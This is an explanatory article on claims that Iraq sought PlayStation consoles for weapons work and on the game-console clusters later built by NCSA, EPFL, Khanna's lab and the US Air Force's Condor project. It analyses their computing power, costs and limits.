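There is no publicly known DIA document confirming the purchase, prosecution over the consoles, or finding by weapons inspectors that Iraq had them. Some consoles could still have reached Baghdad unrecorded, since people searching for centrifuges and nerve gas had little reason to count them. But a military project built on 4,000 consoles would have needed a large room, racks, network equipment and programmers, and investigators who interviewed Iraq's weapons scientists would probably have heard about it. They also found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme, one of the uses Farah's sources had in mind for the consoles.

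Legends Revealed's *Did Iraq Really Use Playstation 2 to Help Develop Their Weapon Systems?* rates the story false. It is safer to call the claim about 4,000 PlayStation 2s unsupported, and the purchase of 1,400 original PlayStations may well have happened. The story has also kept growing. Make Tech Easier says the DIA investigated the matter publicly, whereas Farah described a secret report and investigations by two other agencies.

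### What 4,000 consoles could have done

The suggestion that a drone needs 12 to 15 PlayStation 2s is strange. An autopilot reads its sensors perhaps 100 times a second and each time calculates how far to move the control surfaces. If each calculation takes 10,000 operations, a generous estimate, the autopilot needs a million operations a second, or about one six-thousandth of one console's rated peak. Fifteen consoles would also weigh more than 60 pounds, a heavy load for a small aircraft. They would make more sense on the ground, drawing maps or displaying pictures for an operator, but one or two would be enough for that.

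Iraq's missiles were limited by their design rather than by computing power. John Carey, a defence consultant who had seen Iraqi missiles up close during the 1991 Gulf War, told Huffman that the old Soviet designs were too inaccurate to be a threat, however good the computers. Eric Newhouse, who worked for a video game review site, thought the console's graphics might help with design and modelling, but that a powerful ordinary computer would be much better for calculating a trajectory. The suggestion that consoles could help Iraq build nuclear weapons is no stronger. The Department of Energy had found that personal computers were enough for a first, simple bomb, and Iraq had no test data to check a more ambitious simulation against.

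The total computing power does look alarming on paper. At Sony's rating of 6.2 gigaFLOPS each, the consoles would reach

4,000 × 6.2 gigaFLOPS = 24,800 gigaFLOPS, or 24.8 teraFLOPS.

The fastest computer in the world at the end of 2000 was ASCI White, which IBM had built for nuclear weapons simulations at Lawrence Livermore. Its peak speed was 12.3 teraFLOPS. Anyone who compared the two figures would conclude that the game consoles Iraq had reportedly bought had twice the computing power of ASCI White.

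Such a comparison leaves out much of what made ASCI White useful. ASCI White's peak figure was for double-precision arithmetic, and it sustained 4.9 teraFLOPS on the Linpack test, while the consoles' figure is a single-precision peak. ASCI White had about 6 terabytes of memory, while the 4,000 consoles would have had a total of 128 gigabytes, roughly a fiftieth as much, split into separate 32-megabyte pieces. ASCI White's processors also shared a fast, purpose-built interconnect, whereas Sony sold no network adapter for the PlayStation 2 in December 2000.

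Experts at the time disagreed about whether anyone could link the consoles. Newhouse said the PlayStation 2 could not be linked as shipped. Wilson (2000), replying on a security mailing list, criticized the experts for not doing their research and pointed to GScube, a Sony system that already combined PlayStation 2 technology in parallel. But GScube was a separate product for professional graphics, with specially made boards and extra memory, so it showed only that Sony could connect Emotion Engines. A retail console had sockets for data cables, but it lacked an operating system that would let its owner write programs for a cluster, and it was designed to reject discs Sony had not approved.

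According to Smith on Linux.com, a New Scientist source said that if he were building such a cluster right away, he would buy Sega's Dreamcast, a rival console that already had a high-speed link and could run Linux. Majak noted that desktop PCs of up to 6,500 MTOPS were easier to find than the PlayStation 2, which was scarce that Christmas. He assumed a determined buyer would want "something much more powerful than a chip in a toy".

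### The PlayStation 2 cluster in Illinois

Within three years, American scientists at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, had built a PlayStation 2 cluster to find out whether cheap games hardware could do scientific work. Sony had made this practical in 2002 by releasing a Linux kit for the console, with a network adapter and a hard disk. Markoff (2003), in the New York Times, reported that NCSA chose the PlayStation 2 because of this kit. Installing Linux on Microsoft's Xbox, by contrast, was almost impossible.

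Four scientists worked on the project part time. They bought 100 consoles at retail prices, put 70 in a rack and kept 30 back, possibly for a large display. One of the four, Craig Steffen, told Markoff that they spent a lot of the time cutting the consoles out of their plastic packaging. In the finished system, 65 consoles did the computing, 13 on each of five shelves. Users logged in and developed programs on another four, and the staff tried out new software on the last one, according to Make:'s *Linux cluster, made from 65 PlayStation 2s!* (2006).

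The whole system cost a little more than $50,000. The consoles, at under $200 each, accounted for less than $20,000 of that, and the rest presumably went on the Linux kits, the network and the rack.

An Ethernet network with a Hewlett-Packard switch connected the machines, which ran standard software for scientific clusters. The Message Passing Interface let a program on one console exchange data with copies of itself on the others, while the Portable Batch System and the Maui Scheduler queued users' jobs and allocated consoles to them. Sony's kit also gave programmers direct access to the console's vector units. Dan Reed, NCSA's director, said that as far as the centre knew, nobody else had tried to make these consoles work as one large Linux cluster.

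NCSA's researchers told Markoff that the system might be capable of half a trillion operations a second. This was a rounded estimate of peak speed; Sony's rating gives 403 gigaFLOPS for the 65 computing consoles. A Washington journalist compared the half-trillion figure with the US export limits on computers. Ross (2003), in *more on Creating A Supercomputer from Playstations*, noted that the House of Representatives had refused to revisit those limits the week before, although terrorists could presumably buy game consoles at Toys R Us.

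The consoles were far slower on real work. Jackowski (2003), who had read the project's test pages, told a Linux users' mailing list that the latest documented test gave about 300 million operations a second per console. That is 5% of Sony's rating, or about 20 gigaFLOPS for all 65 consoles. The team blamed the poor result on inexperience with the hardware, so later programs may have done better. The console's slow main memory would still have limited many of them.

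#### Programs that ran on it

One of the first useful programs simulated quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the force that binds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. Reducing the cost of these simulations would have been valuable in itself. The NCSA researchers said that QCD problems used more computing time than any others on the Department of Energy's supercomputers.

QCD suits a machine like this unusually well. Physicists replace space and time with a four-dimensional grid and attach a three-by-three table of complex numbers to each link between neighbouring points. Multiplying two of these tables takes 198 additions and multiplications on 36 real numbers, or 5.5 operations for each number fetched, which is not far short of the eight the console needed to run at full speed. The data can also be compact. The tables for a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 × 32 points, which has about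 524,000 links, fill 38 megabytes in single precision, or 0.6 megabytes per console when divided among 64.

Chemistry went less well. Todd Martínez, then a chemist at the University of Illinois, adapted GAMESS, a widely used program for calculating the energies and structures of molecules, to run on the PlayStation 2. The first version calculated energies correctly but ran slowly, largely because the console had no hardware for double precision, which chemists can't easily do without. They may want the energy of a water molecule, about 76 hartrees (the usual unit), to a millionth of a hartree. That takes eight digits, one more than single precision reliably provides.

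To get real speed from the vector units, Martínez's group had to write key routines in assembler, in which each line is a single instruction to the chip. Martínez later told NVIDIA, the graphics chip company, that this was "very tedious" and that he did not want to rewrite the whole program that way. In NCSA's *Reflecting chemical intuition* (2008), he said that programming such hardware in its native state was fun for about a week and then just a lot of work. A weapons laboratory would have had to do the same work for every program it moved to the consoles. Chu (2003), in *This Supercomputer Got Game*, also expected each application to need its own tuning.

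#### What held it back

Memory was the most obvious limit. The 65 computing consoles had about 2 gigabytes in total, as much as a single well-equipped workstation of the time, and the operating system took a share of each console's 32 megabytes. Several supercomputer specialists told Markoff that the small memory and slow data transfer would rule out broader uses. Gordon Bell, a computer scientist at Microsoft, thought the cluster might be best at driving the wall-sized displays that the Defense Department used, a task close to what the consoles were made for.

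The network was slower still. Sony's adapter could carry at most 100 megabits a second, or about 3 million single-precision numbers. The Emotion Engine could in theory do 2,000 operations in the time one number took to arrive from a neighbouring console.

Steffen recalled in The Verge's *The rise and fall of the PlayStation supercomputers* (2019) that the cluster "worked okay" but not superbly. Two memory bugs were outside the team's control. Every time a program ran, it left that console's operating system unstable, and someone had to restart it. The team closed the project fairly quickly.

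Ordinary PCs were already a better buy. In August 2003 the University of Kentucky announced KASY0, a cluster of 132 PCs with AMD processors. It sustained 471 gigaFLOPS on a single-precision version of Linpack and cost less than $39,500, according to CowboyNeal's *Supercomputer Breaks the $100/GFLOPS Barrier*. That works out at $84 per gigaFLOPS. At the speed Jackowski reported, the console cluster cost about $2,500 per gigaFLOPS. The thirtyfold gap is only a rough guide, because the tests were different and the Kentucky machine had newer parts. But KASY0 cost less than the console cluster, and its measured speed was higher than the consoles' theoretical peak.

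Reed was interested in where consumer hardware was heading. Markoff mentioned an Nvidia graphics card for PCs that could do 51 billion operations a second, eight times the Emotion Engine's rating. The NCSA researchers hoped to apply their experience to the next generation of machines. Martínez did so in 2007, when he moved his chemistry programs to Nvidia's chips.

The Illinois results allow a better estimate of what Iraq would have gained. At 300 million operations a second each, 4,000 consoles would have reached 1.2 teraFLOPS in single precision if linking them had not slowed them down. That is a quarter of the speed ASCI White sustained on Linpack, but it would still have made a large computer by the standards of 2000. However, linking 4,000 machines over Ethernet would have slowed them severely on anything except jobs that split into independent pieces, such as trying thousands of variations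 on a small design. Iraq would also have had to wait until 2002 for the Linux kits, smuggle in a kit for every console as well as the network equipment, and restart the machines after each run.

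## PlayStation 3 clusters in research laboratories

The PlayStation 3, which went on sale in November 2006, removed several obstacles that the PlayStation 2 cluster in Illinois had faced. It had eight times as much main memory as the PlayStation 2 and a network port ten times as fast. Its Cell processor was about 25 times as fast in theory, and owners could install Linux without buying a kit. Scientists were linking consoles within months.

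### How the Cell works

Sony, Toshiba and IBM designed the Cell processor mainly for games and video. Its one general-purpose core runs the operating system and assigns work to eight simpler vector cores, which do most of the arithmetic. Linux users on a PlayStation 3 could use only six of the eight. Sony disabled one in every console, which let it use chips with one faulty vector core, and reserved another for its system software.

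Each vector core runs at 3.2 GHz and can multiply and add four single-precision numbers per clock cycle. These eight operations per cycle give a peak of 25.6 gigaFLOPS per core, or 153.6 gigaFLOPS for six cores. In double precision, each core handles only two numbers at a time and cannot start a new instruction every cycle, so its peak falls to 1.8 gigaFLOPS. Six cores then reach about 11 gigaFLOPS, one-fourteenth of the single-precision figure.

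Each vector core has 256 kilobytes of local memory for both its program and its data, and it can calculate only on data stored there. The program has to specify every transfer to and from the console's main memory. The core requests one block of data, requests the next while it processes the first, and then sends the first results back. If the transfers take longer than the calculations, the core waits. In an ordinary PC, the processor's cache fetches data automatically, so most programmers never have to think about it.

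The PlayStation 3's main memory delivers 25.6 gigabytes a second, or 6.4 billion single-precision numbers. To keep six cores busy, a program has to use each number it fetches in 24 operations, three times as many as on the PlayStation 2.

The Cell processor's design put many customers off. In *The PlayStation Supercomputer* (2018), the computer scientist David Bader recalled that the Cell needed "skilled and specially-trained programmers". Peter Hofstee, one of the chip's designers at IBM, said that businesses were reluctant to write software that would run on nothing else. This was less of a concern for a research group that used one program for years.

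There was also an easier way to program the chip, though it sacrificed some speed. Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, tried it in *The CBE Hardware Accelerator for Numerical Relativity* (2009) on a program that simulates a disturbed black hole. One calculation took up nearly 75% of the running time, so he copied that part to the vector cores and let IBM's compiler arrange the transfers. By Amdahl's law, the whole program could become at most four times as fast, because the other quarter stayed on the general core. It became 3.885 times as fast, and using more than six vector cores brought almost no further gain. Khanna ran the test on an IBM server with the same version of the Cell. His baseline was the Cell's own general core, so the result does not show how the chip compared with a good PC.

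### Why the console was cheap

IBM also sold the Cell in servers, which cost far more than the console. *PS3 Cell Overview* (Kerekes, 2007), a presentation at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory, listed a server with two Cells at $17,000 and a PlayStation 3 at $500. The server therefore cost about $42 per gigaFLOPS of peak single-precision speed, compared with about $3 for the console. The US Air Force made a similar comparison when it ordered 2,200 consoles and found a gap of about ten times, according to GameSpot's *US Air Force orders 2,200 PS3s*.

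The consoles' low price was partly due to volume. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, another Department of Energy laboratory, pointed out that the games market would lead to mass production of the Cell and make it as cheap as ordinary PC processors. Sony also sold the early consoles at a loss, as console makers often do, because it expected to earn the money back on games. A laboratory that wanted a console only to run Linux bought no games, so Sony was in effect subsidising its research, and would have subsidised a foreign weapons laboratory in the same way.

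These clusters were possible because of OtherOS, a menu option that let owners install Linux on the console's hard disk. They could then write and run their own programs without Sony's approval. Kurzak, Buttari and colleagues (2008) noted in *The PlayStation 3 for high-performance scientific computing* that the available versions of Linux came with standard compilers for C, C++ and Fortran. According to HotHardware's *Blunderingly, Sony Nukes PS3 Supercomputing*, most owners never used OtherOS, but university clusters depended on it. Sony removed OtherOS in 2010.

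Linux on the PlayStation 3 ran under a hypervisor, a layer of Sony's software that limited its control of the hardware. The hypervisor blocked access to the graphics chip and its 256 megabytes of memory, and all network traffic had to pass through this layer. North Carolina State University's *Sony PS3 Cluster (IBM Cell BE)*, a user guide for an eight-console cluster, states that the hypervisor should not affect the processors but that its effect on the network is unknown.

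### The 2007 study of the console's limits

Buttari, Dongarra and Kurzak (2007), at the University of Tennessee, measured that effect in *Limitations of the PlayStation 3 for High Performance Cluster Computing*. Dongarra had created the Linpack test. For comparison, the three described IBM's Cell server, which had 512 megabytes of memory for each processor and a fast InfiniBand interconnect. The console had 256 megabytes and gigabit Ethernet, which has a nominal speed of a billion bits a second.

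The team connected four consoles through a switch and tried three versions of the standard message-passing software. The hypervisor slowed the traffic, so the best result was about 600 million bits a second, or 60% of the nominal speed. At that rate a console receives 18.75 million single-precision numbers a second, while its six vector cores can do 153.6 billion operations. The cores can therefore do 8,192 operations for each number that arrives. The figure for the PlayStation 2 was about 2,000, so the gap between computing and network speed had widened.

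#### Multiplying matrices on four consoles

For their main test, they chose to multiply large matrices, or grids of numbers, which is about the most favourable job for such a cluster. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations on only 2*n*² numbers, so larger matrices require more work for each number sent.

Each console held a quarter of each matrix. At every step, the consoles that held the next strips of the two matrices sent copies to the others that needed them, and then all four multiplied their strips and added the products to their part of the answer. The general core could handle the messages while the vector cores calculated, so the slower of the two activities set the pace. Keller, a master's student in Lyon who wrote a report on the study under the same title, sets out the formulas. For four consoles they come to:

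network time = 32*n*² bits / 600 million bits per second

computing time = 2*n*³ operations / (4 × 153.6 billion operations per second)

Doubling the matrix size *n* quadruples the network time and multiplies the computing time by eight. The two times are equal when *n* is 16,384, and above that size the network no longer limits the cores. But even at 16,384, the two matrices and their product would take up about 805 megabytes on each console, three times its memory.

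The largest matrices that fit comfortably in memory have about 8,192 rows and columns and take up 201 megabytes per console. Sending the strips takes 3.6 seconds and the arithmetic takes 1.8, so the vector cores are idle at least half the time. With one vector core per console, the arithmetic takes 10.7 seconds, and the strips can be sent while it runs. Six cores are therefore only three times as fast as one.

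The measured speeds closely matched these predictions. With six cores, the consoles ran out of memory before the matrices were large enough for the network transfers to finish while the cores were still computing.

Keller criticised the study for testing only four consoles and not comparing them with another kind of cluster. The lack of a comparison matters more, because a typical PC of 2007 had a much slower processor but several times the memory, so a gigabit network could keep up with it more easily. The consoles might still have had the advantage on price, but these measurements are not enough to tell.

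#### A job that suits the console and one that does not

The console does much better when the data stay inside it. Two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns and their product fill 201 megabytes, which fits in one console. Multiplying them takes 137 billion operations, or 0.9 seconds at peak speed. The peak is a realistic guide here because Barnell, writing about the US Air Force's consoles, cites a test by Daniel Hackenberg that reached 99.43% of it on matrices that fit in memory. Loading the two matrices over the network takes 1.8 seconds. If the program then does a hundred multiplications before it sends back an answer, it computes for about 90 seconds and uses the network for less than three.

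A program that multiplies one of those matrices by a single column of 4,096 numbers, as many simulations do at every step, uses each of the matrix's 16.8 million numbers in only two operations. The six cores could do the arithmetic in 0.2 milliseconds, but reading the matrix from main memory takes 2.6 milliseconds, which limits them to about 8% of their peak speed. If the matrix first has to be sent over the network, the transfer takes 0.9 seconds and the cores are idle more than 99.9% of the time.

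Careful programming can reduce the effect of the limit. Barnell described a way to multiply matrices too large for a console's memory by dividing them into blocks and fetching these from the local hard disk as well as the network. He argued that this could let a cluster stay close to its peak speed. The method depends on doing thousands of operations on each number, so it would not help with the second job.

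### Codebreaking and password recovery

Arjen Lenstra's group at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), in Switzerland, used a cluster of about 200 consoles for encryption research. Codebreaking mostly uses whole numbers, so the Cell's slow double-precision arithmetic did not matter.

Its first projects concerned MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Secure websites identify themselves with certificates signed by a trusted company. The company signs only the certificate's fingerprint, so its signature is also valid for any other certificate with the same fingerprint. Researchers had known since 2004 that MD5 allowed such matches, but some companies still used it. In *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008), Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, including Lenstra, reported that they had prepared a matching pair of certificates and had a company sign the harmless one.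 The other let them issue certificates that all common browsers would trust. They dated it August 2004 so that browsers would reject it as expired if anybody stole it.

The search for the match took 200 consoles one to two days. Hackaday's *25c3 hackers completely break ssl using 200 ps3s* (2008) equates this to the work of 8,000 ordinary processor cores, or $20,000 of computer time rented from Amazon. At about $400 each, the consoles cost $80,000, so a group that needed only one such search would have spent less by renting. Lausanne ran its consoles for much longer.

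In 2009 the cluster set a record against elliptic-curve encryption. In this kind of encryption, a computer adds a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, which gives another point. Both points are public, and anyone who works out the number has broken the key. *Solving a 112-bit Prime Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem on Game Consoles*, by Bos, Kaihara and colleagues, describes how the consoles found a 112-bit secret number.

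Each console followed 2,400 paths at once, all moving from point to point by the same fixed rule. Once two paths reach the same point, they continue identically, and a short calculation gives the secret number. A server cannot store every point, so the consoles sent it only those ending in 24 zero bits, about one in 17 million. Two paths that have met both lead to the same stored point, where the server detects the duplicate.

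Each Lausanne console took about 42 million steps a second but sent at most 160 bytes a second. The consoles did not need to exchange data with one another, so 215 of them did 215 times the work of one. In the matrix test, by contrast, the network was too slow even at 75 million bytes a second.

The calculation ran from 13 January to 8 July 2009 and took about 85 million billion steps. Bos and colleagues improved their program during the run and estimated that the final version would have finished in less than four months. The previous record, for a 109-bit problem, had taken some 10,000 computers 549 days.

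The record did not threaten encryption in real use. The team estimated that a 128-bit problem requires up to 256 times as many steps, each somewhat slower. The same cluster would need roughly a century to solve it, and about ten million years to solve a 160-bit problem. A government with 21,500 consoles could solve the 128-bit problem in a year, but no plausible number of consoles would make the 160-bit problem feasible.

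Passwords are often easier to break than the encryption itself because people choose short ones. In 2009, according to GameSpot, the Cyber Crimes Center of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement said it had begun using networked PlayStation 3s to open encrypted collections of child pornography. Guessing passwords, like searching for a cipher key, can be divided almost perfectly among consoles, but each extra character multiplies the work by 62 if it can be any letter or digit.

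### Black holes in Massachusetts

Khanna's cluster in Dartmouth is the best example of consoles used for floating-point simulation. He used it to study the gravitational waves, or ripples in space and time, that a star or small black hole produces as it falls into a much larger black hole. By the end of 2007, he and his colleague Glen Volkema had linked eight consoles running Linux (Route Fifty, 2007). Sony had donated most of them. They would have cost less than $4,000 at retail, according to Game Industry News' *Linked PS3s Become Supercomputer*.

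Khanna said the eight consoles ran his code as fast as 200 processors of a supercomputer. His black hole program needs double precision, and the vector cores of the eight consoles had a combined double-precision peak of about 86 gigaFLOPS, or 0.43 gigaFLOPS for each of the 200 processors. A typical supercomputer processor could reach several gigaFLOPS in 2007, so the comparison holds only if the processors he meant were old or ran the code inefficiently, as is common in grid simulations.

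The cluster had grown to 16 consoles by the time of a study led by Lior Burko of the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Anyone could build it for about $6,000, while a single simulation on a rented supercomputer could cost $5,000, according to *Playstation 3 Consoles Tackle Black Hole Vibrations*. At that price, the consoles paid for themselves with the second simulation, not counting electricity and the programmers' time.

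Khanna's simulations also suited the consoles because a large, slightly disturbed black hole is symmetric enough to model on a two-dimensional grid, typically with about a hundred times as many points in one direction as in the other. A grid of 10,000 by 100 points, with four double-precision values at each, would take up 32 megabytes and fit in one console's memory. If 16 consoles divided it along the longer direction, each would hold 62,500 points and need only a few hundred from its neighbours at every step.

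Khanna kept adding consoles, some donated by Sony and the Air Force Research Laboratory, until he had more than 400. His page at the University of Rhode Island lists 15 papers that used results from the cluster. The first was published in 2008 and the last in 2017, seven years after Sony withdrew Linux support from the PlayStation 3.

He also used the consoles for codebreaking. In 2014, a cluster of 176 tested 50 billion keys a second in an international contest, according to UMass Dartmouth (2014). If it could test keys at the same rate for DES, the 56-bit cipher that was once the US government standard, it could try every key in about 17 days.

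### Folding@home

Far more PlayStation 3s did scientific work in homes than in laboratories. Folding@home, a project started at Stanford University, simulates how proteins fold, partly to understand diseases in which they fold wrongly. In March 2007 Sony released a program that let any owner contribute without using OtherOS. The console downloaded a piece of work, calculated for hours while its owner was not playing, and sent back the result.

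That September Folding@home passed 1,000 teraFLOPS, most of it from consoles. The world's fastest supercomputer at the time sustained about 280 teraFLOPS on Linpack, a benchmark that requires all the processors to work together on one problem. The Folding@home figure is not directly comparable because it adds up the speeds of machines working separately.

A protein-folding simulation is hard to split across such a system. It moves every atom a tiny distance at each step, and each step depends on the one before, so a second console cannot start on the later steps. The researchers therefore ran thousands of short simulations from different starting positions and combined the results statistically. A home connection that uploads a million bits a second can send 31,250 single-precision numbers each second, and the vector cores could do nearly 5 million operations in the time it takes to send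 one number. A connection this slow is practical only for work that runs for hours without outside data.

The project's scientists also had no control over the machines, which their owners could switch off at any moment, and Sony and Stanford decided what the program did. A laboratory cluster was thousands of times smaller, but its owner could run any program on it and keep the data secret, which a weapons designer or codebreaker would insist on.

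### Simulations that need more memory

The jobs that ran well on consoles used little data and exchanged very little of it between nodes. Many military simulations need more data and more communication between nodes, though some might still have been workable on consoles.

The airflow model described earlier, with a billion points and 40 gigabytes of double-precision data, would need at least 200 PlayStation 3s holding 200 megabytes each, compared with 1,250 PlayStation 2s. Each console would hold a cube about 171 points wide and exchange about 7 megabytes with its neighbours at every time step, which would take about 0.09 seconds at the speed measured in Tennessee. If every point requires 1,000 operations per step, the arithmetic would take at least 0.46 seconds. Communication would therefore take less than a fifth of the running time, largely because the Cell is so slow in double precision.

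Those 200 consoles would have had a theoretical peak of about 2.2 teraFLOPS in double precision and cost $100,000 at 2007 prices. That is just over a sixth of the peak of ASCI White, the fastest computer of 2000. But a simulation usually keeps more than one copy of its data while it calculates the next step, and each console would have had only about 50 megabytes left for any further copies, Linux and the program.

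## The US Air Force's Condor Cluster

The largest PlayStation 3 cluster belonged to the US Air Force. Its research laboratory in Rome, New York, brought the Condor Cluster into service in November 2010, ten years after the reports that Iraq was collecting PlayStations for military use. Condor had more than 1,700 consoles, and the laboratory used them mainly to turn radar signals into images and to read damaged text.

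### From eight consoles to 1,700

Richard Linderman, a senior scientist at the laboratory, took a PlayStation 3 home soon after its launch and began experimenting with it, according to Griffiss Business Park's *AFRL assembles one of the largest, fastest and cheapest supercomputers!* He then asked his team to link eight consoles. In 2007 the team flew eight consoles and a server on an aircraft to produce radar images of an area 1.5 kilometres across, according to Linderman's *Architectural Considerations for a 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous HPC* (2010).

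The Air Force then ordered 300 more. Gizmodo's *Air Force Buys 300 PlayStation 3 for Research* quotes the order, which described the console's processors as the only brand with the features the laboratory needed "at an acceptable cost". By 2009 the laboratory had 336 consoles in 14 groups of 24, with an ordinary server managing each group. The cluster had a single-precision peak of 53 teraFLOPS and cost $361,000, of which the consoles accounted for only 37%.

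In June 2009 the Defense Department awarded the laboratory $2 million for a much larger system, GameSpot reported, and the laboratory set out to buy another 2,200 consoles. In its justification, quoted in Computerworld's *US Air Force taps PlayStation 3 for research*, the laboratory called the console "the only viable technology" for the job. It compared a server with two Cell processors, which could cost up to $8,000, with two PlayStation 3s, which cost about $600. Each Cell in the server delivered just over 200 gigaFLOPS and each console about 150, so the server cost about $20 per gigaFLOPS and the consoles about $2.

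That calculation only compares two ways of buying a Cell. Graphics cards competed more closely with the console on price. Linderman's 2010 price list includes an Nvidia Tesla C1060 card at $1,300, with a peak of 1.04 teraFLOPS. He doubted that programs could use more than two-thirds of that peak, but even at that rate the card cost $1.88 per gigaFLOPS, compared with $2.48 for a $380 console. But a card needs a server to hold it, while a console is a complete computer. One server could hold two cards and also manage two dozen consoles, so the laboratory bought both cards and consoles.

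Consoles had become hard to find by then because Sony was replacing the original model with a slimmer one that could not run Linux. *Air Force may suffer collateral damage from PS3 firmware update* (Webster, 2010) reports that bidders had to supply a letter from Sony certifying that the consoles were available. The laboratory reduced its order to 1,700, and on 6 January 2010 a small company called Fixstars won the contract for $663,000, or $390 per console. According to The Verge, the consoles were in a warehouse outside Chicago, and the Air Force needed many meetings to persuade Sony to sell them.

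### 1,760 consoles or 1,716?

The Air Force announced Condor on 17 November 2010 in Littell's *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*, which gives the number of consoles as 1,760. Many later articles repeat that figure. But Graham's *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (2010), a military news article published less than three weeks later, gives 1,716, as does the laboratory's technical paper, Barnell, Wu and Linderman's *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (2013).

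The lower figure, 1,716, is more reliable because it matches the design, in which 78 servers managed 22 consoles each. Littell writes that 84 servers did so, which would make 1,848 consoles. Condor did have 84 servers, but six of them were gateways where users logged in, according to Barnell's *Integration, Development and Results of the 500 TeraFlop Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (2011), a presentation by the laboratory's director of high-performance computing. None of these sources explains 1,760. It equals 80 groups of 22, so it may come from an earlier plan or include 44 spares.

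The reported number of graphics processors varies for a similar reason. Littell gives 168, two for each of 84 servers, while Barnell's presentation lists 156, two for each of the 78 servers that managed consoles.

### How the parts fitted together

Each of the 78 servers had two six-core Intel Xeon processors, two Nvidia GPUs and 24 or 48 gigabytes of memory. A server prepared the data for a job, sent pieces to its 22 consoles and collected the results. The consoles ran Linux and sat on metal shelves like those sold in department stores, according to Stars and Stripes' *Turning PlayStations into power stations*.

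Condor had two networks. The first connected the consoles' gigabit Ethernet ports to 39 switches, which connected to the servers through 10-gigabit switches. A message took 60 to 70 microseconds on average, even when it crossed three switches. The second network used InfiniBand to link the servers to one another at 20 gigabits a second, 20 times the nominal speed of a console's port. The consoles could not use this network because they had no InfiniBand connection.

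A program that exchanged a lot of data could therefore run on the servers and GPUs without the consoles. So could a program that needed a lot of memory, since all 1,716 consoles together had 439 gigabytes, less than a sixth of Condor's 2.8 terabytes. Stars and Stripes also reported that the slow links between consoles limited which programs would run efficiently.

### Where the 500 teraFLOPS came from

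The consoles had a combined single-precision peak of 264 teraFLOPS, or 153.6 gigaFLOPS each. Barnell attributes another 230 teraFLOPS to the servers and their GPUs, so the consoles accounted for 53% of the total peak. The Xeon processors can account for only about 21 of the 230 teraFLOPS, so the GPUs would have supplied about 209, or 42% of the total.

Counting the GPUs gives a lower figure. Each of the 156 cards had a peak of about 1 teraFLOPS, so their combined peak was roughly 160 teraFLOPS. Condor's total would then be about 445 teraFLOPS, with the consoles contributing 59%. Barnell's presentation lists a separate 22-teraFLOPS GPU cluster alongside Condor, which may explain part of the difference.

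In double precision, the consoles supplied a much smaller share of the cluster's peak performance, about 19 of 98 teraFLOPS. The GPUs supplied about 68 and the Xeons about 11.

The $663,000 contract for the consoles was a third of the $2 million budget. Linderman had planned to spend about $500,000 on servers and $220,000 on GPUs, leaving roughly $600,000 for networks and everything else. The consoles provided more than half of Condor's single-precision peak for a third of its cost. The GPUs were even more cost-effective, providing more than a third of the peak for 11% of the cost, though they depended on the servers.

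Barnell also reported a sustained speed of 271.6 teraFLOPS, including 171.6 from the consoles. That is exactly 100 gigaFLOPS for each of the 1,716 consoles, so the laboratory probably tested one or a few and multiplied. The total does not show that Condor ever ran a single program at that speed.

Condor's reputation as one of the world's fastest computers is also doubtful. Barnell told Graham that it was about the 35th or 36th fastest. But the TOP500 list ranks computers by their measured double-precision speed on Linpack, and Condor's 500 teraFLOPS was a single-precision peak. According to The Escapist, the laboratory was still waiting in 2011 for benchmarking software that it hoped would confirm the claim.

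### Radar pictures of a city

Condor's most demanding job was processing synthetic aperture radar data. An aircraft sends out radar pulses as it flies and records the echoes. A computer combines echoes from many points along the flight path to produce a picture as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The laboratory wanted a new picture of a city-sized area every second so that analysts could play back the hours before an explosion or an ambush.

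The laboratory used backprojection. For every pixel and every pulse, the program calculates the distance from the aircraft to that spot on the ground, finds the part of the echo that would have returned from that distance, and adds it to the pixel. Echoes from a real object reinforce one another over many pulses, while the rest tend to cancel out. Because the program treats each pixel separately, it can allow for hills and valleys. But a picture of *N* by *N* pixels made from *N* pulses takes *N*³ of these steps.

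#### Fitting the job into a console

The servers first cleaned up the echoes and reordered the bytes, since the Xeon and the Cell store them in opposite orders. The consoles then formed the image. A whole image and its radar data would not fit in a vector core's 256 kilobytes of local memory, so the team cut the image into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. An image of an area one kilometre across had 12,408 blocks. All the pixels in a block are at nearly the same distance from the aircraft, so for each block the core needed only about 80 of the roughly 32,000 samples in each echo.

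The team did most of the arithmetic in single precision, but the distances needed more precision. The radar's wavelength was about three centimetres, so the program had to calculate each distance to within about a millimetre. For an aircraft ten kilometres away, that requires eight digits, and single precision reliably provides only seven. The program therefore computed a double-precision square root for every pixel and pulse, which was slow on the Cell.

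The team first tried to estimate each square root from the previous one, but the results were accurate only to about a centimetre. The team then noticed that the distance changed at an almost constant rate from pulse to pulse. At 7,500 pulses a second, a batch of 512 pulses lasts 0.07 seconds, and the aircraft's path over that time is nearly straight. The program could therefore calculate the exact distance for the first and last pulses and fill in the rest in equal steps. This cut the work for each pixel and pulse from 96 operations to 71, and the running time from 32.1 seconds to 20.8.

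Barnell and colleagues ran the improved program on a console and on a Xeon server:

| | PlayStation 3 | Xeon server |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the same job | 20.8 seconds | 13.1 seconds |
| Sustained speed | 35 GFLOPS | 56 GFLOPS |
| Price | $380 | $3,000 |
| Price per sustained GFLOPS | $10.76 | $53.48 |
| Power | 111 watts | 513 watts |
| Power per sustained GFLOPS | 3.1 watts | 9.1 watts |

The console was slower, but each gigaFLOPS cost a fifth as much and needed a third as much power. The console reached only 23% of its peak speed, whereas Linderman had reported 60 gigaFLOPS, or 40% of peak, for backprojection two years earlier. The two programs, or the ways of counting operations, must have differed.

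The comparison slightly understates the console's cost because a console in Condor could not work without a server. Adding one twenty-second of the price of a $3,000 server to each console raises its price per gigaFLOPS to about $14.60. The Xeon then costs less than four times as much per gigaFLOPS, before adding the cost of Condor's switches.

#### How large an area?

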